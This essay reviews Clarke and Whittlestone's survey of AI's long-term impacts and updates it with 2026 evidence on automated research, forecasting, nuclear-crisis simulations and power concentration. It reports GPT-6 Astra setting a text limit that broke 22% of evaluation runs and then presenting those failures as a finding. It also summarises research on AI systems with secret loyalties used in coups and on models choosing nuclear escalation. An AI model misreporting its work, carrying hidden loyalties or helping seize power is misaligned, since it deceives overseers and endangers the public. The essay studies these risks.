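# Clarke and Whittlestone's survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI

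## Where the survey came from and how it was made

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* is a paper by Sam Clarke, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jess Whittlestone, who had left Cambridge in early 2022 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. They put it online in June 2022 and published it that year at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They examine how AI could change the world for people who will live long after us, and whether the change would be for the better. The paper covers five areas: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, how a society forms its beliefs, and the values that steer humanity's future. It mostly summarizes arguments that other people had already made and points out the gaps.

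Clarke and Whittlestone had both already worked on related questions. *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) distinguishes three levels of what people mean when they call AI "transformative". In an October 2021 forum post, *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, Clarke separated arguments that spell out exactly how AI goes wrong from arguments that say only that very powerful AI may arrive this century and would matter enormously. Clarke thought the general kind was stronger and that, if so, people should work on a broader range of problems. A reader replied that general arguments give very little guidance on what to do, just as knowing that the climate is "messed up" is less helpful than knowing that greenhouse gases warm the planet. In the survey, Clarke and Whittlestone keep the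 breadth of the general argument but look for particular routes by which AI could matter.

### Two camps and four dimensions

Around 2020, people who studied AI's effects on society tended to fall into two camps. One worked on current or imminent harms, such as biased algorithms, lost privacy and crashes of self-driving cars. The other worried about AI that could match or outdo humans at nearly everything, usually called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researcher Seth Baum had labelled them "presentists" and "futurists", and they didn't get on well. Some presentists thought the futurists were a distraction from real problems, and some futurists thought their own problem mattered far more than all the others. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had already called the divide a mistake in a 2019 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

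Whittlestone's contribution was to go after the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for several different things at once. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as the ones society is grappling with today, and then defined long-term issues by technology, as the ones that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone pulled the bundle apart into four dimensions:

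- **Capabilities:** do you study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do you study immediate effects or effects much further in the future?
- **Certainty:** do you prefer effects we understand fairly well or more speculative ones?
- **Extremity:** do you care about effects of every size or mainly about the very large ones?

Each of these is a spectrum. The first two are about time, while certainty and extremity are closer to reasons for picking one problem over another.

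Confusing them leads people to argue about different questions without realizing it. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who argued that superhuman AI is no threat because experts in a poll didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Etzioni was criticizing, had never based his argument on its coming soon. They actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to make progress.

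The split between capabilities and impacts matters most for the later survey. Treating them as separate axes reveals an area that neither camp was paying much attention to, which is the very long-term effects of AI systems that we have now or will have soon. Questions in this area include whether injustices from current algorithms could irreversibly damage equality, and how data-hungry applications will affect privacy norms decades from now. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research there because others had neglected it.

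Later in 2020, MichaelA, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), responded to Prunkl and Whittlestone in *Link and commentary: Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. MichaelA took "very long-lasting" to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, and saw no obvious way for today's biased algorithms to matter on that scale. If the phrase meant only decades, then it was a different subject. This seems like a fair challenge. Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked good questions but hadn't explained how today's AI could have such lasting effects, and a large part of the survey is an attempt to explain this.

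*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an undated piece from the Trust & Technology Initiative in Cambridge, recommends another alternative to the two camps, which is to look 5 to 15 years ahead. That is a far shorter horizon than the survey's. Work on present harms tends to react to mistakes after they happen, and work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions now. The period in between may be a "sweet spot", when people can foresee effects and still have time to change them.

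The divide has persisted despite all of these proposals. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. The separation may be weaker than this suggests, since their keyword count put 51% of authors with at least two papers in a mixed group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score about 3,500 papers and classed 95.4% of them as not engaging with the other field. Only 59 papers really bridged the two. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) repeats the old complaint about distraction, arguing that a focus on humanity's survival looks neutral but draws attention towards imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms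 that are harder to quantify. This objection applies only partly to the survey, since it covers discrimination and inequality.

### What counts as a long-term impact

Clarke and Whittlestone define a long-term impact as one that many future generations would feel, not only ours or the next. They take their idea of the far future from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. There it means everything from some time *t* onwards, where *t* is a surprisingly long time after the decision in question, say 100 years. In the survey, the decision is to develop or deploy some AI technology, and the definition doesn't require that technology to be very advanced. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that effects on the far future should dominate our most important choices, but their definition doesn't depend on that claim.

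The survey then looks for four kinds of effect. AI could:

- make a **global catastrophe** more or less likely, for example by helping somebody find a pathogen deadly enough to kill hundreds of millions;
- change the odds that humanity dies out early, which the survey calls premature **human extinction** (a speculative example from the longer version of the text is tiny self-replicating machines that outcompete organic life and eat up the earth's resources);
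- make **lock-in** more or less likely, meaning that some important feature of the world stays fixed for an extremely long time, as when a totalitarian regime becomes too robust to fall;
- cause some other **trajectory change**, a persistent difference in how good the world is at every point in the far future, such as the end of all disease.

The words "more or less likely" mean that AI that prevents a pandemic counts just as much as AI that starts one. The first item fits the definition less easily than the rest, because a catastrophe is an event, and people might recover from even a terrible one within a few generations. Clarke and Whittlestone cite a 2015 blog post by Nick Beckstead for the claim that a catastrophe could still matter in the far future, and don't argue for it themselves.

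We can picture all four using the curve in Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which shows how well things are going for humanity at each moment. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, and the value of an action is the area between the curve we would have had without it and the one we get with it. For example, extinction drops the curve to zero from some date on, while ending all disease raises it at every point after the cure.

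Some people count speeding up economic, scientific, legal or moral development as another kind of effect on the far future. Clarke and Whittlestone leave it out, in a footnote, because they find the arguments for it less certain. They don't elaborate, but Ord gives a possible reason for hesitation in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. He shows that whether faster progress is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity.

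Suppose AI brings all progress forward by one year. If humanity still ends on the same date, we benefit, because we lose a year at today's level and gain a year at the level we will have reached by the end, which could be far higher. If the end also comes a year earlier, we lose the year at today's level and gain nothing. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so the footnote looks sensible. Faster progress can still count in the survey when it changes one of the four things on the list, for instance if a treatment arrives in time to stop a pandemic.

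### Why AI, and why the effects might fade

Clarke and Whittlestone expect AI to have such effects because it could be a general purpose technology. An unusually wide range of people use such a technology, it has a lot of room to improve, and it leads to further inventions around it. The steam engine and electricity are the standard examples, and both changed societies far more than most inventions do.

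The argument is decent, but by itself it supports only the claim that the effects are large. A large effect can still wash out, meaning that it fades because the same thing would soon have happened anyway. The survey's example is the light bulb. If Edison hadn't invented it, somebody else probably would have soon after, so it's unclear that his getting there first made any lasting difference. Electric light itself still matters, but by the survey's definition a long-term impact has to come from somebody's decision, and the world would have ended up in about the same place without Edison's.

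According to the survey, one reason an effect might last is that it comes just before something irreversible happens. If an AI tool that helps people reason better about ethics only brings moral progress forward by a few years, the benefit may well fade. But if the progress comes just before people permanently settle some global norm or institution, those few years could matter a great deal. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, another forum post, makes a similar point with "attractor states", conditions that tend to persist for a very long time once the world has entered them. The world could enter some of them fairly soon. That helps with the worry that nobody can predict the far future, because you would only need to foresee the entry and have some reason to think the state will last, though the latter is still difficult.

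### One sentence of method

Clarke and Whittlestone describe their method in a single sentence. They surveyed papers on the societal impacts of AI broadly, identified potential impacts of the four kinds, grouped these into areas, and researched each area further. They don't report which databases they searched, what terms they used, how many papers they read, or how they decided which papers to include.

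By comparison, the two studies of the safety and ethics camps have documented selection methods, which readers can disagree with and other researchers could repeat. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and ended up with 6,442. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the complete proceedings of two ethics conferences and added safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers, all retrieved by 9 July 2025.

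This limits what the survey can show. It is good evidence that serious people have made these arguments, and it shows how the arguments fit together, but it is weak evidence that the five areas are the right ones or that nothing important is missing. Even its remarks about gaps are hard to interpret. Clarke and Whittlestone report that they struggled to find work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way, but a reader can't tell whether the work didn't exist or they looked in the wrong places. More than a dozen references in the longer version are blog or forum posts, many of them by people from the long-term camp. But a strict search of journals would have missed a good share of the arguments, because in 2022 people were making them on blogs and forums.

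The paper also gives no probabilities. It isn't a poll, although Clarke had worked on one with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett that asked researchers about AI risk. The SSC Podcast (2021) covered that poll alongside an older one of 550 people with some claim to be AI experts. In the older poll, people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. Readers may not trust such estimates much, but the survey offers none of its own. It describes what AI "could" do, which is compatible with a probability of one in two or one in a million.

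### The forum version and the companion chapter

Clarke posted a longer version on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 July 2022. It adds a passage on conflict between AI systems themselves, and it has more to say about digital people, hypothetical computer simulations of people that might be as conscious as we are. (A footnote grants that many readers will be sceptical of the idea, with good reason.)

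The survey opens with three takeaways, which Clarke and Whittlestone say are not original. The first is that advanced AI might go extremely well or extremely badly for humanity, and the outcome is still open. The second is that AGI is not necessary for long-term impacts. The third is that several separate pathways lead to such impacts, and any one of them could be enough by itself.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's chart had already allowed for long-term impacts from AI short of AGI, and the survey suggests some. Clarke and Whittlestone think many of the impacts could come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that can do most tasks between them, though none is a general intelligence. Some could plausibly come from less than that, and they point to their sections on how AI could worsen conflict and damage a society's shared beliefs. If they are right, somebody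 who thinks AGI is impossible still has reason to read the paper.

Clarke and Whittlestone also wrote a companion chapter, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), which shares a lot of material with the survey but isn't limited to effects on the far future. It sorts the benefits of AI into three groups and the harms into five, ranging from more severe conflict to humans losing control of the future, then discusses what happens when values such as privacy and medical progress are in tension. It proposes three aims for governance: enabling the benefits while limiting the harms, getting better at anticipating impacts, and finding legitimate ways to decide when people disagree.

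## Scientific progress and the ways society forms beliefs

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* covers five areas, starting with science. Most of the biggest changes in human history came at least partly from scientific or technological breakthroughs. Modern medicine, for example, has given people much longer lives. Clarke and Whittlestone think the most important effect AI could have on science is to speed it up.

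### Four routes to faster science

AI could make individual scientists more productive. The survey's example is Elicit, a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which helps people review literature and brainstorm research questions. AI could also help science indirectly, by taking over the production of consumer goods so that more people can become scientists, and by growing the economy, which would leave more money for research. Finally, AI could automate research itself, coming up with the ideas and running the experiments.

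Clarke and Whittlestone expect automation to have the most dramatic effects. It takes decades to raise and train a scientist, but you can copy software as many times as your computers allow, and the copies can work in parallel at all hours. This helps most in fields where progress depends on testing very many hypotheses.

Automating research would sometimes only bring forward discoveries that people would have made eventually. In other cases it might overcome an obstacle that had effectively stopped them. The survey's example is protein folding, or working out what shape a protein takes. Biologists had struggled with it for years because there were too many possibilities to try, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough. AlphaFold 2 isn't a great example of automated research, though, because people still chose the problem, designed the neural network and decided how to train it.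 Each "hypothesis" it tested was a set of the network's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

Some discoveries could have lasting benefits. Better ways to generate or store energy would make catastrophic climate change less likely, and understanding ageing might let us slow or reverse it. But faster progress in biology could also let someone with little expertise make a dangerous pathogen from easily available materials. More speculatively, Clarke and Whittlestone worry about atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology that could make it much easier to develop weapons at scale. Nobody has developed it, and it may not be feasible.

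### Which breakthroughs would matter in the long run?

Clarke and Whittlestone don't count merely speeding up science as a long-term impact, so they have to show that some breakthroughs would have lasting effects. They suggest that AI might achieve something otherwise impossible, perhaps the end of all disease, or might bring a breakthrough forward just enough to avert a disaster such as a pandemic. They leave open which breakthroughs would have long-term impacts, and how many.

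The disease example is weaker than it looks because scientists without AI might also end all disease in, say, 300 years, which is short compared with the far future. AI would then have spared many generations a lot of suffering, but it wouldn't have made the world better at every later point.

The pandemic example is more convincing, because here the order and timing of discoveries can make a permanent difference. Suppose a vaccine against any engineered virus is ten years away, and the tools for an amateur to build such a virus are fourteen years away. If AI doubles the speed of all research, we get the vaccine in five years and the tools in seven. The vaccine still comes first, but the gap shrinks from four years to two. If governments need three years to manufacture the vaccine and get it to everyone, the speedup leaves them too little time. Faster science can therefore be dangerous even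 when it speeds up protective and harmful technologies equally, if the rest of society doesn't speed up too.

Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that AI could make science advance very quickly and that this would "likely" affect the far future, though nobody can yet say whether for good or ill. Much depends on whether AI speeds up risky fields more than protective ones, on who uses the results, and on how governments handle them. They seem right that the direction of the effects is uncertain, but "likely" is a bit stronger than their argument supports, since they had just left open which breakthroughs would have such impacts. One possible defense is that, among a great many breakthroughs, at least one would probably come just before something irreversible.

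### Automated research in 2026

In 2022 Clarke and Whittlestone asked what AI would need to be able to do to automate a significant part of science in different fields. Mathematics now provides part of an answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

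OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to solve the problem. Staff divided the agents into groups, some trying to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others trying to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without internal friction in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them this solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Turning the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI put the cost of a similar effort for a customer at $15 million.

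This is very close to what Clarke and Whittlestone had in mind when they wrote about software running in parallel at all hours. People still picked the problems and decided where to send the agents, but the agents found the proof. Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, because a program can check a proof in hours, whereas a biologist may wait months to find out whether a drug works.

This proof itself probably won't affect the far future, because OpenAI's head start, like Edison's with the light bulb, is unlikely to matter for long. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already solved a version of the frictionless problem in August. In November they released a proof for Navier–Stokes that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. But they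 also relied heavily on AI, so we can't tell how long mathematicians would have needed without it.

The episode might do more lasting damage to how mathematicians work together. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, although it denies having seen their work. Live Science reported Tao's warning that a rumour is now enough to set off a huge AI effort, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. Clarke and Whittlestone don't discuss whether faster science could become more secretive.

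AI research is another field where automation has gone far. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic measured this. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents. Its model Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but none of the work was fully autonomous. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised.

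Claude did the rating, which isn't ideal, but there is also some outside evidence. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a set of benchmarks had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence.

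More open-ended research is still difficult for AI. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning projects and designing graphics. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any of the tasks. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which would be a problem if AI were used to check AI's research.

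An example from the month before shows how this can go wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The best models met about 65% of Epoch's criteria in that round, which Hong and colleagues count as failing the task because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

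### The pacing problem

If science speeds up and government doesn't, then new technologies will spend longer without suitable rules. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this to New York in the late 19th century, where power lines spread without regulation and killed a number of people. They give several reasons why law tends to fall behind:

- Developers know much more about their technology than the people who govern it.
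- Technology companies can pay far higher salaries than governments, so they attract the best people.
- Groups that benefit from the current rules lobby to keep them.
- Governments need to act before a technology is hard to change, but at that stage it's difficult to know what its effects will be. People call this the Collingridge dilemma.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it got an unusual amount of access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is reasonable, but the redactions leave legislators relying on conclusions they can't check.

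Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that governance and evaluation are struggling to keep pace with AI, and state laws show why. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits, but the audits don't start until 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the industry may be quite different by the time a law takes effect a year and a half after it passes.

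Another approach is to slow down the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a lab should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. Given the survey's point about lobbying, it's a little surprising that the head of a company is asking for new rules. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

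### How AI could help or harm a society's beliefs

A society also needs to notice its problems and agree on what to do about them. Clarke and Whittlestone use the term "epistemic processes" for the ways a society produces and spreads information, evaluates claims and makes decisions.

AI could improve the ways society forms beliefs by giving earlier warnings. Researchers had already used machine learning to predict how Zika and Covid-19 would spread, and better systems might detect the next outbreak sooner. AI could also help groups prove that they are behaving responsibly. For example, if AI monitored the riskiest biotechnology labs, a country could show others that its research was safe without relying on their trust. Tools like Elicit could help people reason about hard questions, such as how to make group decisions or how to build AI that does what its designers intend.

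Clarke and Whittlestone spend more time on the harms. Social media algorithms may already be making people more polarised, and AI makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce. Future systems could tailor their arguments to each person. Such persuasion can also do good, and the survey mentions a *New York Times* chatbot that helped readers persuade their friends to get vaccinated. But if many groups with different ideas used these tools, society might split into separate communities that hardly talk to one another, even if nobody intended this. People who know that much content is manipulative might also stop trusting all sources, including reliable ones.

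These harms would matter in the long run mainly because they make catastrophes worse. If a pandemic deadlier than Covid-19 arrived when few people trusted public health advice, the death toll could be much higher. Clarke and Whittlestone see more reasons for worry than for optimism about AI's effect on these processes. They were judging the arguments available in 2022, many of which were based on systems as weak as GPT-3.

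### Persuasion and forecasting

Persuasion tools could do harm without changing many minds. People may choose chatbots that already agree with them, which could protect them from being persuaded of anything new but make it even harder for different groups to understand each other.

Recent forecasting results give some support to the hopeful side. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In spring 2025, professional forecasters were still clearly ahead of the best bots.

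If a health ministry can get professional-quality forecasts cheaply, it has a better chance of preparing for an outbreak. But the ministry has to pay attention to them, and governments haven't made much use of good human forecasters. The contest also can't show how well AI predicts events decades away, because nobody can grade those forecasts yet.

The survey's pessimism looks a little less justified than it did in 2022, because some of the tools that could help a society reason have improved very quickly. But the same progress could also strengthen persuasion tools, so it doesn't overturn the survey's conclusion.

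### Could the effects last?

None of this evidence can establish an effect on the far future. A forecasting contest or an experiment on persuasion is usually over within months, but the survey is about effects that might begin a century from now, and people could change their minds many times before then. An experiment also changes what one group hears while the rest of society stays mostly the same. If everyone had access to persuasive AI, people might become more suspicious, rival persuaders might cancel each other out, and governments might pass new laws. To draw conclusions about the far future from an experiment, you need a reason to think the change would sustain itself.

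Some people who work on AI and epistemics think that AI could, through feedback loops, make us much better or much worse at working out what is true than people have ever been. People with good information and reasoning tools are better at recognising what else would improve their reasoning, while people with bad tools are less likely to notice the problem, particularly when somebody powerful would prefer that they didn't. Proponents of this view cite the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good reasoning that reinforced itself, and cults that make members cut contact with friends and family who ask questions as an example of the opposite. On this view, it matters a lot which AI tools people build first and who uses them.

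This argument addresses a gap in the survey, which explains how AI could damage a society's beliefs but barely covers why the damage would persist. The argument doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, since people leave cults and societies have recovered from long periods of propaganda and censorship. Its defenders accept that self-correcting forces exist, but think AI might change things too quickly for them to work.

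If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, it would help to find out early whether a particular AI system is improving or worsening the way people form beliefs. One proposal is to compare how well an AI persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of any claim, true or false. Another is to have researchers make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as they can and see whether the people it advises notice. Forecasting questions are useful for this because the correct answers are known within a few months.

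## Conflict, power and control of the future

The remaining areas in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* are conflict, power and the values that shape humanity's future. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss them separately, but the three discussions form one argument about who decides how the future goes.

Clarke and Whittlestone think that for most of history, nobody really decided how the future would go. When a technology or custom gives people an advantage over their rivals, it tends to spread whether or not anyone likes the results. Their best example of this competitive pressure is Japan, whose rulers largely got rid of firearms and kept a samurai-dominated society for over 200 years. After 1853, facing the threat of Western colonisation, Japan had to adopt firearms again, along with Western customs and institutions that its elite hadn't wanted. Similarly, farming societies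 gradually killed off hunter-gatherers because farming could feed more people, and states that didn't industrialise fell behind those that did.

AI might change how much control people have over the future. If it helps rivals make deals they can trust, people could stop racing one another and choose the future they want. If one group wins the race outright, it could choose for everybody. And if AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, humans might not get to choose at all.

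The Japanese example also shows the claim's limits, because Japan's elite kept the society it wanted for two centuries and gave it up only when stronger outsiders arrived. Competition seems to override people's values when rivals are close enough to hurt them, but a few well-chosen cases can't show how often this has happened.

### Promises and threats

Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI could help rivals make better commitments. For example, two countries might both be better off without nuclear weapons, but neither wants to disarm first because the other could promise to follow and then keep its own. AI could help them write an assurance contract, in which each country's promise to disarm takes effect only if the other makes it too. AI could also improve translation between rivals and give them reasons to share information truthfully. If this prevented arms races, people could spend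 the money on whatever they valued most, possibly throughout the far future.

An assurance contract solves only part of the problem, because a country can still sign and then cheat. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought research report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests a stronger solution in which rivals could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. This might make the deal trustworthy, but a bad deal would then be very hard to undo.

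Being able to make credible commitments also helps those who make threats. In the longer version of the survey, Clarke and Whittlestone worry about conflict between AI systems. If digital people are possible, an AI system could threaten to create enormous numbers of them and make them suffer unless its opponent gives in. Even a system that isn't cruel could do this to achieve a goal, as long as its opponent cares about suffering. It might also be transparent enough to prove that it would carry out the threat. This is very speculative, and an opponent who could prove that it never gives in would have less to fear. But it's a good reason not to assume that more credible commitments always make the world safer.

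### How automation could escalate a war

Automated border patrols might fire on each other by accident and set off a wider conflict. A system that predicts wars might wrongly warn that an attack is coming. Leaving the final decision to a human helps less than you might hope, because automation speeds everything up and gives that person less time to notice a mistake. Competitive pressure makes this worse, because a country that expects its rivals to automate may do so before its own systems are ready.

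AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence without making any decisions. A country usually won't strike first if its enemy would have enough weapons left to hit back. The enemy might lose that ability if AI makes hidden launch sites easier to find, or helps hackers disable the systems that commanders use to give orders. A country that fears losing its ability to hit back has a reason to launch early in a crisis, while it still can. Clarke and Whittlestone add that data centres and chip factories could become tempting targets, or something to fight over.

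Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe. They do think the weapons raise the risk of one, and that regulating them would be good practice for regulating more advanced AI.

Clarke and Whittlestone think AI is more likely to do lasting harm than good in this area, because they saw more attention and money going into capabilities that worsen conflict than into those that help cooperation. They give no figures for either, so their view is closer to an informed impression than a finding.

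### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models behave in crises like these. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player.

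Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only one of these, by Gemini, was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them.

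GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a test without time pressure would have made it look much safer. High credibility didn't guarantee peace. Two copies of Claude, which had good reason to believe each other, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. I don't put much weight on that single game, though, because two copies of GPT-5.2 were also credible and lasted 40 turns.

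The set-up may have encouraged aggression. Payne described one state's leader to the models as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and the games had winners and losers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint when they asked eight models single multiple-choice questions. In 76 crisis scenarios, varied by country and wording, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

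Some of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, independently each time, would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly that length. That is still far below 64%, so extended contests with a rival probably bring out behaviour that single questions don't.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a leader could still get bad advice from a model that would have recommended something else if asked again.

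### Gaining power

A group could gain power suddenly if it built much stronger AI than anyone else and used it to overpower everybody. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which succeeded partly because of better technology.

Power could also shift gradually, through the economy. AI companies with more data, computing power and talent can make better products, which bring in more customers and more money to spend on all three. AI could also reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages make up 60% of a country's income and the owners of capital get the other 40%. If AI takes over nearly all work and wages fall to 2% of income, people who own no shares or machines will have almost nothing to trade. Governments could tax the owners and share out the money, so whether this leads to lasting poverty depends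 largely on who has political power.

Clarke and Whittlestone also consider that AI could speed up economic growth and reduce poverty. They think more extreme inequality is a real possibility on current trends, but admit there was little analysis of whether it would have long-term effects. This gap is important because wealth and power have often changed hands within a few generations.

### Keeping power

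Whoever gains power could use AI surveillance to find and suppress opponents. They could also build their goals into AI systems that run society and that, unlike human successors, could keep those goals for a very long time. The survey covers this in a few sentences. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman analyse it in detail, assuming that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

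They start with how regimes have ended in the past, through foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion by soldiers or citizens. They also use Japan's return to firearms as an example of outsiders disrupting a stable society. A world government would have no outsiders, AI systems wouldn't age, and a ruler with a loyal AI army wouldn't need human soldiers who might change sides. This is a problem for the survey's hope of escaping competitive pressure, because that pressure has also helped bring down some terrible regimes.

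A regime would also have to stop its goals from changing by accident. It could store many copies of them and go with the majority whenever the copies disagreed. If each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged, the chance that most are damaged is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. These figures hold only if the copies are damaged independently, which is a reason to keep them far apart.

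Copying doesn't help if an AI system changes its mind because it has learned something new. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest regularly resetting systems to an earlier version and having less experienced copies supervise the others. A regime frightened enough of change could even stop people from doing philosophy.

They conclude that a dominant institution could probably last for millions of years, though they argue mainly that this is possible and say little about how likely it is. Their argument about storing information seems strong, but their argument about values is weaker, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows every way in which an AI system's values might drift. They fill about half of the survey's gap by explaining how extreme concentration of power could last, but they start with an institution that already dominates the world and don't show how today's monopolies or low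 wages would lead to one.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, supplies some of the missing steps. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces these people, a leader may no longer need anybody's consent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three things that would make a coup easier:

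- **Open loyalty:** a head of state could insist that military robots obey the head of state's orders, even illegal ones.
- **Secret loyalty:** the head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the military.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves.

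A plotter wouldn't have to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure no one person commands enough military AI to stage a coup.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Anthropic has since automated more of its research, which has brought some of the conditions closer to being met. According to the forum post *Here Are The Pathways*, there is still little empirical research on AI-enabled coups.

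Together, the two Forethought reports make a decent case that a small group could seize power and keep it. They do much less to show that ordinary inequality would last. A country could have very unequal incomes for decades without a coup and then become more equal again.

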